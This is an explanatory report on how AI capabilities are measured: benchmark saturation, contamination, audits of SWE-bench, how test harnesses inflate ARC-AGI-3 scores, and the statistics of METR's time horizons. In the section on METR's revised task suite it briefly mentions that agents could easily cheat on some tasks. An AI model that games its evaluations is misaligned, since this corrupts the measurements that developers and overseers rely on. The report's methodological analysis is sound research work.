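# Measuring and Forecasting AI Capabilities Beyond Standard Benchmarks

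## Capabilities, benchmarks and what test scores leave out

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as repairing a fault in a program, proving a theorem or summarising a contract. Researchers cannot observe a capability directly, so they infer it from performance on tasks. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems. Early benchmarks for language models mostly posed questions with short answers. Newer ones often test agents, which are AI models that work on a task over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser. An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and changing the harness can move the score as much as changing the model.

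Benchmarks become less useful as AI systems improve. In 2010 the best image-recognition system mislabelled 28.2% of the pictures in a well-known contest, compared with 5.1% for the better of two human annotators, and by 2015 machines had overtaken that annotator (Karnofsky, 2025, *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*). A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces this process in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from genetics to international law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so about 93% is the highest score possible without cheating, and the leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%.

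MMLU is one of many saturated benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Solaiman et al., 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and classed nearly half as saturated, with older ones more often saturated. Benchmarks curated by experts took longer to saturate, but keeping the test data private did not delay saturation. Even Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025 as a much harder successor to MMLU, is now listed as a "legacy" test in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis.

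A benchmark may separate systems well and still measure something other than its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability that people take it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to language models. One part of construct validity is coverage. A set of Python bug fixes covers only a small part of software engineering, so a high score on it is weak evidence of the ability to design a system from scratch. Another part is correlation, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) models statistically. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate, and more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of an unrelated skill.

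Contamination, the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data, undermines construct validity. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the model can then reproduce a solution instead of deriving it. They add that this distinction is hard to draw in research mathematics, where recombining published techniques can be legitimate work.

### Capability, score, use and economic effect

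Talk of "AI progress" tends to conflate four things. The first is what a system can do with the best set-up anyone has found for it, which matters most to people worried about misuse, since a determined attacker will look for that set-up. The second is its score on a test with one harness, one budget and one scoring rule. The third is what it does in ordinary use, where people give vague instructions, keep the default settings and catch only some of the mistakes. The fourth is the economic difference it makes, which depends on how much time people save after checking and correcting the output, and on whether that part of the job was a bottleneck.

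Benchmark scores and usefulness can move in opposite directions. In 2025, while scores on coding benchmarks were climbing steeply, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools. The developers estimated that the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had actually worked 19% slower, The Indian Express reports. METR later estimated that the effect had probably since become a speedup of about 20%. In a milder example from December 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI #197* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had gained in intelligence but become less useful in many ways, and he kept working mostly with an older model from Anthropic. This is one user's impression, but he could not have determined from benchmark scores which model was more useful to him.

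### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, draws its problems from real GitHub issues (bug reports or requests for changes) in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a change that resolves the issue. Hidden tests then check the change. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved, while others already pass and must still pass, which catches changes that break something else. The problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

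The best model of 2023 solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench. Many of the problems were unfair, so OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of them. In August 2024 it published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the top score on Verified was 80.9%. The two figures come from different sets, and the later set is cleaner, so the rise somewhat overstates how much the models improved.

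Progress on SWE-bench Verified had also slowed, with scores rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. The auditors took the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accept only one particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another 18.8% have tests for features that the description leaves out.

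The 59.4% applies only to the hard remainder, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or some 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all the others are sound, a system that repaired every fault correctly but could not guess the unstated requirements would score around 84%. The leading systems had already reached 80.9%, which left very little room to measure further improvement.

Some models could apparently infer the unstated requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning mentioned the software release in which the missing parameter first appeared. When the auditors probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with hints, all three reproduced details of fixes or problem statements word for word. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training, and stopped reporting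 scores on it. The company has an interest in which tests its rivals report, but it published the task names and transcripts for anyone to check.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a set of longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on the audit, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with human supervision flagged 200 tasks, and a team of engineers flagged 249. Overly strict tests lower scores, while tests with poor coverage raise them by accepting incomplete repairs. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model with a pass rate of 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, which suggests that passes due to poor coverage,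 guessing or contamination are not rare.

Better tests would help, but perhaps only to a limited extent, because pass/fail scoring discards much of the information about performance. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) re-scored published runs on eight benchmarks and found that neighbours in the top ten of SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in its tests. Many agent tasks also yield a quantity, such as a speedup or a contest score, that pass/fail scoring hides. In a re-run of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, models that tied on pass/fail differed more than tenfold on the underlying quantity. Hu attributes much of the apparent saturation to the scoring and argues that a harder pass mark only postpones it.

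### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with a human baseline. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, published two headline results for it on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

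The lower figure comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The higher one comes from a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The two headline runs also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The full results allow a cleaner comparison:

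| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, switching from the Standard harness to the adapter raises Astra's score by 36 to 81 points. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scores 34 points higher than its best result in the Standard harness. The adapter run also cost less at maximum effort, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 for the standard run.

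OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The argument is self-serving but hard to dismiss, since OpenAI's own products run with these settings and any developer can switch them on. ARC Prize also has a good reason for keeping the Standard harness, because a shared interface gives a consistent comparison between models from different companies. It now reports results from both harnesses and labels which is which.

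Both numbers are therefore legitimate, but scores from different harnesses should not be compared with each other. Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the technology site's own coverage, gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large jump. TNW also reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so the effect is not limited to OpenAI's models. A near-perfect score does not carry over to ordinary work, because the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. ARC Prize itself declined to call Astra a general intelligence.

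### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has 50 problems and came out in July 2025. Most of the authors were professors or postdoctoral researchers, who spent weeks on a small research project and then condensed the result into a question whose answer a program can check. The best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote that some of the problems might resist AI for decades.

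FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted 14 months before models saturated it. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 38%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

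Two facts complicate that curve. First, Epoch AI revised the problems between the 38% and 97.6% scores. The change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrections and 7 removals, which left 43 problems, 41 of them private. (Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 out of 41.) Nearly two fifths of the original tier was thus faulty in some way, and the earlier scores may well have been too low. Second, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original tier, with solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 25% on the problems OpenAI had and 55% on those it did not have, the opposite of what one would expect if access had given an unfair advantage. The samples are small, and the check covers an earlier model than Astra.

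Although Tier 4 was saturated, AI systems still did poorly on its successor, a test by Adamczewski and Bloom consisting of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra scored 3% and the four other systems scored 0%. Tier 4 tested whether systems could reach answers that the problem writers already knew, which is much easier than settling an open question.

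### Four sources of evidence

Repairing faulty tests does not remove a bias that most benchmarks share. Their tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, as Lee points out, whereas a task at work is often tangled up with other tasks and other people, its goal may shift halfway through, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the result was any good. Researchers now draw on four sources of evidence, each with a different blind spot:

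- Automatically scored tasks, including those behind METR's time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate), allow cheap and repeatable comparison of many systems, but they miss any quality that a program cannot check.
- Work that experts grade, such as the professional assignments in OpenAI's GDPval, brings in judgement and overall quality, but it is slow and expensive and it inherits the disagreements of the graders.
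- Records of real use, such as company logs of what agents did, capture work with all its mess, but people choose which tasks to hand to an AI, and the records do not reveal what would have happened without it.
- Experiments on people who use AI, in which chance decides who gets the tool, measure uplift (the change in output or speed that AI causes), but they take months, and newer tools have often replaced the ones in the trial by the time the results appear.

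The sources do not always agree. In November 2026 METR reported continued exponential gains on some capabilities, but its staff found none of the evaluations AI systems had designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Records of AI use can also show rapid change. Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI at 4% in April 2026 and 25% in August, though only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. The sharpest dispute is about agents inside the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's own data that agents fail on real research tasks much shorter than those the benchmark trends imply they can complete, and that the gap is growing.

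## Measuring task difficulty by how long people take

If an agent solves 80% of the tasks on one benchmark and 40% on another, the difference may be due entirely to the tasks, and neither figure gives an outsider much idea of what work the agent can do. METR's time horizon instead measures ability in minutes and hours. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. It published the first horizons in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, with a chart showing the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

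### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR begins with tasks from software engineering and machine learning, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. Each task has written instructions and a program that checks whether the result passes. METR groups similar tasks into families of up to 20.

METR then measures how long people need for each task. It times software engineers, whom it calls baseliners, typically with about four attempts per task. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. If four engineers try a task, one fails and the others need 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the human time for the task is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, which is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average would be 70. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used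 an expert's estimate instead.

Agents then attempt the same tasks on their own, usually eight times each, and the program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task with human time t. The parameter h is the 50% time horizon, since p is exactly one half when t equals h. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, so the step from 10 to 20 minutes counts the same as the step from 10 to 20 hours.

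Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of three tasks. It completes a 15-minute task eight times, a one-hour task five times and a four-hour task twice. A curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 fits these results exactly. It gives success rates of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80% at 15 minutes, 1/(1 + 1) = 50% at one hour and 1/(1 + 4) = 20% at four hours. The agent's 50% time horizon is one hour, although it sometimes completes the four-hour task and sometimes fails the 15-minute one.

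Real results do not fit this neatly, so METR looks for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. To keep near-duplicate tasks from dominating the result, it also divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A task in a family of nine therefore counts a third as much as a task on its own.

The same curve also gives horizons at other success rates (the agent in the example has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes), but these are not separate measurements, because two parameters fix the whole curve. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that, as a result, an agent's 80% horizon can fall when it gets better at the long tasks it usually fails, because the improvement flattens the curve.

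METR estimates the trend by plotting the logarithms of leading models' horizons against their release dates and fitting a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons themselves, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, so the exponential growth is a finding, not an assumption of the method. The straight line is still a modeling choice, and in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss finds that four reasonable models fit the past equally well but disagree strongly about the future. The plot also leaves out some models because METR has limited capacity and skips some releases entirely, as it explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

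### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

The hours in an agent's 12-hour horizon refer to how long engineers took to do the tasks. METR's calculation ignores how long the agent took, so two agents with the same horizon might need ten minutes and ten hours for the same task.

The number also doesn't measure performance on most other things that people do in 12 hours. When Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic, reached about 16 hours on METR's chart in May 2026, some people on social media were alarmed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart covers only software development, and gave the counterexample of watching a new two-hour film and discussing its key plot points sensibly. He also objected that success half the time is a low standard.

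An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour tends to complete some one-hour tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian looked at each system's repeated attempts at each task and found that the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. METR's curve would predict about 60% if attempts were independent. Something other than length separates the two groups of tasks, and a user can't tell from the horizon which group a task belongs to.

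A time horizon also doesn't convert directly into jobs replaced or hours saved, because a job contains tasks of many lengths, and people who work with an agent have to brief it and check its output. METR says that converting a horizon into a speedup is far from trivial. It would require knowing how people perform on tasks of a given length with an agent of a given horizon, and METR thinks this would take much richer data, such as screen recordings or logs from the coding tool Cursor.

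### The task suites since March 2025

METR's first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three sources: SWAA, a new set of short tasks; HCAST, a broader collection that supplied most of the suite; and RE-Bench, which contributed a few machine-learning problems in which the agent has to optimise something. Most of the tasks that drove the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). That range was ample in early 2025, when the best horizons were around an hour. By the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 49 minutes, and the upper end of its confidence interval was more than four times as high.

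In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring programs had errors or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of these, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

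METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the new suite. The table gives some of them, in minutes:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

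The new horizon estimates are lower for weak models and higher for strong ones, which makes the trend steeper, although all except the one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fall within the old confidence intervals. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about 54 times that of the first GPT-4 on TH1 and 91 times on TH1.1. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had reused the old estimates for the earliest models in that calculation.

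The models were the same, so the faster measured progress came almost entirely from the change in tasks. METR had also switched to different software for running the tests, but this made little difference. METR believes the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it describes as a natural result of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria. A doubling time therefore depends on the tasks used to measure it, and a drop from 165 to 131 days between two reports does not necessarily mean that AI progress sped up.

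In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The procedure had penalised steep slopes, a common way to stabilise estimates, and this made every curve slightly too flat. A strong agent passes most of the suite, so most of the tasks are shorter than the length at which its curve crosses 50%, and a flatter curve through those data crosses 50% at a longer task length. The penalty had therefore made the horizons of the strongest models too long, and it had made those of weak models too short. Removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The horizons in the table and the doubling times predate this correction.

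By then the suite was running out of hard tasks. METR made its next large revision on 20 November 2026, with the TH2 tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present it as evidence about the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research and development, a narrower aim than measuring software work in general. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update includes tasks that are more open-ended and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also gives the doubling time on the earlier chart as four months, compared with seven in the first paper.

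Longer tasks restore some headroom, but they make human completion times harder to measure. Four attempts at a 100-hour task would take 400 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeded. As tasks get longer, researchers are more tempted to estimate human times instead of measuring them, and TH1.1 already relied on estimates for most of its long tasks.

### How uncertain the longest horizons are

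Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours on TH1.1. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and does not take the specific number literally. The interval is lopsided because METR has to bracket an agent between tasks it can do and tasks it cannot, as Lee explains, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. As a result, the data can rule out a horizon of one hour but provide little evidence against one of 50 hours.

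METR repeated the calculation for Opus 4.6 with several defensible changes to see how far the result would move:

| Version of the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for errors | 5 h 20 min |

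The second row looks paradoxical because METR scored the agent as doing better on short tasks than it actually did, yet its time horizon fell by a quarter. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be very easy for it. A steep logistic curve gives such failures a probability near zero, so the fitting procedure flattens the curve to account for them, and the flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the curve at the long end.

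The drop on private tasks comes from a few influential tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 did far better on several of these than its predecessor, with scores rising from 0% to 100% on one and from 25% to 100% on another. Training on leaked solutions could produce such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also seems particularly good at optimisation problems in general. METR thinks the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter. For most models, leaving out the public tasks moved the 50% horizon by only 5–10%.

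Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. By comparing baseliners who did the same task, METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. Estimates by researchers or experts are less accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of four. Averaging reduces the error, and on METR's model of the noise, the geometric mean of four attempts would fall within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80% of the time. But few of the longest tasks have four successful attempts. The longest human times are also probably too long on average, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. A task that appears to take 20 hours is more likely to be a 12-hour task with an inflated time than a 30-hour task with a deflated one. The horizons that depend on these times are therefore probably too long as well.

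METR estimated the size of this effect with a technique called SIMEX. METR added more noise to the human times, recorded how the horizon grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the horizon by 36%, though METR had little confidence in the exact figure and could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. As a cruder check, METR capped all human times at eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by 10–15%.

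METR also tried other curve shapes, including some with thicker tails and some with no fixed formula. For Opus 4.6, the resulting 50% horizons differ by a factor of about 1.5. METR considers task selection a larger source of error than any of these choices, often shifting the estimate by a factor of two in either direction. It also notes that reasonable alternatives generally give estimates within the published intervals.

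Most of the alternatives, however, lower the horizons of the newest models. Noise in the human times made no substantial difference to 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5. If the method overstates the horizons of only the latest models, it exaggerates the part of the trend that led many people to conclude that progress was accelerating. Lee wrote in April 2026 that the apparent acceleration of the previous months might be real or a statistical artefact.

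### Whether longer tasks are harder for an AI

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. There is no obvious reason why this should be true. A task may take people an hour because it requires insight, a lot of typing or reading a manual, and these are very different obstacles for a language model.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested the assumption on all 228 tasks in TH1.1, using the results of 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time in METR's formula with a spline, a smooth, flexible curve fitted to the data, and required only that difficulty never fall as human time rises. All the systems share one spline, which converts human time to difficulty for an AI. METR had itself suggested a spline in January 2026, and had tried one without much success. Nguyen and Fithian think that attempt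 failed because METR fitted a separate spline for each system.

Their more elaborate version uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty from the same table of results. The spline gives the expected difficulty for a task that takes humans a given time, but each task has its own difficulty, which can differ from that value because of the task itself or because of a deviation shared across its task family. Repeated attempts by one system at one task tend to end the same way, so the model does not treat eight attempts as eight independent pieces of evidence.

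The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. So a task that takes people 30 minutes is, on average, barely harder for an AI than one that takes them 2 minutes. On METR's chart, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes covers the same vertical distance as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold, but the first is a much smaller improvement in ability.

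A more flexible curve will always fit the existing data at least as well, so it should be judged by how well it predicts new results. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models on four groups and predicted success on the fifth, repeating this for each group. They graded the predictions with proper scoring rules, under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Both of their models beat the baseline in all 12 comparisons, which covered four scores and three ways of weighting the tasks. The baseline was a variant of METR's method with a single slope for all systems, which METR had also found to predict better than its standard method. For most individual systems the advantage is too small to be certain, and the evidence for the spline comes from pooling the systems.

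The reanalysis substantially changes the estimates for six GPT-4-era systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves almost coincide. The flat region therefore matters little when comparing Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Opus 4.5, but it does affect measurements of growth from 2023 onwards, because the trend passes through it.

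The two statisticians also plotted each system's ability directly, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and visibly better than the statisticians' own corrected horizons did. The trend in METR's chart thus seems to be a good record of ability on this suite, but the labels in hours, which made the chart famous, are only approximate.

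They add a warning that is relevant to METR's November update, which appeared a month later. Even if someone builds tasks well beyond 30 hours, difficulty may not continue along the straight line. It might level off again somewhere between one week and one month of human work, or rise sharply, and a method that assumes a straight line would not detect either. Horizons would shoot up without much gain in ability if difficulty leveled off, and would stall while ability kept growing if it rose sharply.

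How long a task takes also depends on who does it. One of METR's eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program with a graphics processor (GPU). The blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* notes that someone who knows the codebase might finish it faster, while someone who doesn't know GPU acceleration would take longer. A contractor new to the code spends part of those hours learning what its maintainers already know. Contractors are a reasonable comparison for an agent, which also starts without that knowledge. But for a company's own experienced staff, an eight-hour horizon probably corresponds to less than eight hours of work.

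### Witkin's case against the graph

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are well measured. Nathan Witkin disputes both assumptions in *Against the METR graph*. He argues that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers, and that it is hard to name anything of substance we can learn from it.

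His first objection is that the tasks are contrived. Much of the evidence comes from METR itself, which listed several systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every task, which restricts the format of solutions and leaves less need for sensible value judgements. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require the careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. Working engineers regularly face the conditions that are missing or rare in these tasks, and each is likely to increase a task's difficulty for an agent more than it increases the time a person needs.

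In the original paper, METR checked whether the trend depends on tidy tasks. It labelled each task on 16 "messiness" factors, which it chose because they were likely to distinguish real work from its tasks and to affect how well agents do. It found similar, though noisier, trends on various subsets of its tasks. It also calculated horizons for SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come from real software projects, and found exponential growth there too. These checks make it less likely that the growth is limited to the cleanest tasks. They do not answer Witkin's objection, because a program scores even the messiest task in the suite, and SWE-bench Verified also relies on automatic tests. The more open-ended tasks in the November 2026 update go further towards answering it. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor calling the move towards more creative evaluations a welcome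 change.

Witkin's second objection is that METR based its results on an exceedingly small and biased sample of its peers, and was less open about this than about its artificial tasks. The sample is certainly small, with about four attempts per task. Every horizon is too long if the baseliners are unusually slow or have little reason to hurry, and too short if they are unusually skilled. Counting only successful attempts adds another bias, since the people who finish a hard task may well be the fastest ones. METR lists failed attempts by baseliners among the factors its model does not yet take into account.

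When METR published the first results, it argued that its conclusions would hold even if there were large errors in the comparison between people and models. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, correcting the error lowers the line on the chart without changing its slope. Even a tenfold error would change the predicted arrival date of a given capability by only about two years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each.

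This is a good answer if the error is the same for short and long tasks, but METR's later work gives some reason to doubt that. Its long tasks depend mostly on estimates, which are noisier than measurements, and the longest human times are the most likely to be exaggerated. An overestimate that grows with task length makes the trend line too steep and the doubling time too short. Witkin's conclusion that the graph is close to meaningless still seems too strong to me, since human time predicts success well across most of the suite and on held-out tasks. His doubts about the baselines apply most strongly to the newest models, where the graph attracts the most attention.

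### Time horizons in other domains

Researchers can calculate a horizon in any field, not only software, if they have a set of tasks, the time people take on each, and a record of which systems passed them. But the calculation produces a number even when human time has little to do with difficulty, so they need to check in each field that the two are related.

The method has worked fairly well in mathematics. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies it to Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing a program. The study compares METR's curve, which uses the logarithm of human time, with one in which the chance of success decays exponentially with human time itself. Both curves rank the models similarly and give horizons of the same order of magnitude. The study still treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark,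 because they depend on the choice of human baseline, the family of problems and the mix of attempts available for each model. A two-hour horizon on Project Euler is therefore a different quantity from a two-hour horizon on METR's software tasks.

Elsewhere the relationship is weaker. When METR compared several domains in July 2025, it found little correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and it questioned whether the time horizon was a sound measure there, as Nguyen and Fithian recount. They also cite April 2026 work by Mertens and colleagues, who used thousands of evaluations by workers and found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If length does not predict difficulty in most office work, people cannot use the rising software time horizon on METR's chart to predict which office tasks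 agents will be able to do next.

Defenders of the chart often reply that many benchmarks show the same exponential pattern, which would be a remarkable coincidence if METR's figures were an artefact. Witkin responded in a comment at Transformer, which ran his article, that the human times for many of the other benchmarks were guessed by annotators rather than measured, that the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and that AI companies train their models aggressively for all of them. The benchmarks' errors may therefore be correlated, in which case their agreement is not independent confirmation of the trend. Time annotations can also change the measured rate of progress. METR found a shorter doubling time on SWE-bench Verified than on its own tasks, and attributed the difference to the annotations rather than to faster progress.

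Because of such cases, Nguyen and Fithian regard human time as one of several possible external scales for difficulty. They propose plotting difficulty against any candidate scale before reporting ability on it, and suggest that the most informative scale for robotics may not be human time.

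## Combining many benchmarks into one scale

Timing people is expensive, and researchers don't need it to rank AI systems. They can estimate a test's difficulty from the scores of the systems that took it, and a system's ability from its scores on tests of known difficulty. Item response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks, estimates both at once. It can place two systems on one scale even if they never took the same test, provided that other systems and tests link them. This is useful because old and new models often have few informative tests in common. MMLU no longer separates the leading models, and FrontierMath Tier 4 is too hard to reveal much about GPT-3.

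In the common two-parameter version, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. One unit below gives 27%. A steeper slope means that scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrower range of ability.

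METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of C and the logarithm of human time in place of D. But METR measures difficulty by timing humans on the tasks, whereas item response theory infers it from the models' results.

Suppose three models have taken some of three benchmarks, all with a slope of 1:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 27% | not tested |
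| Middle | not tested | 88% | 50% |
| New | not tested | not tested | 73% |

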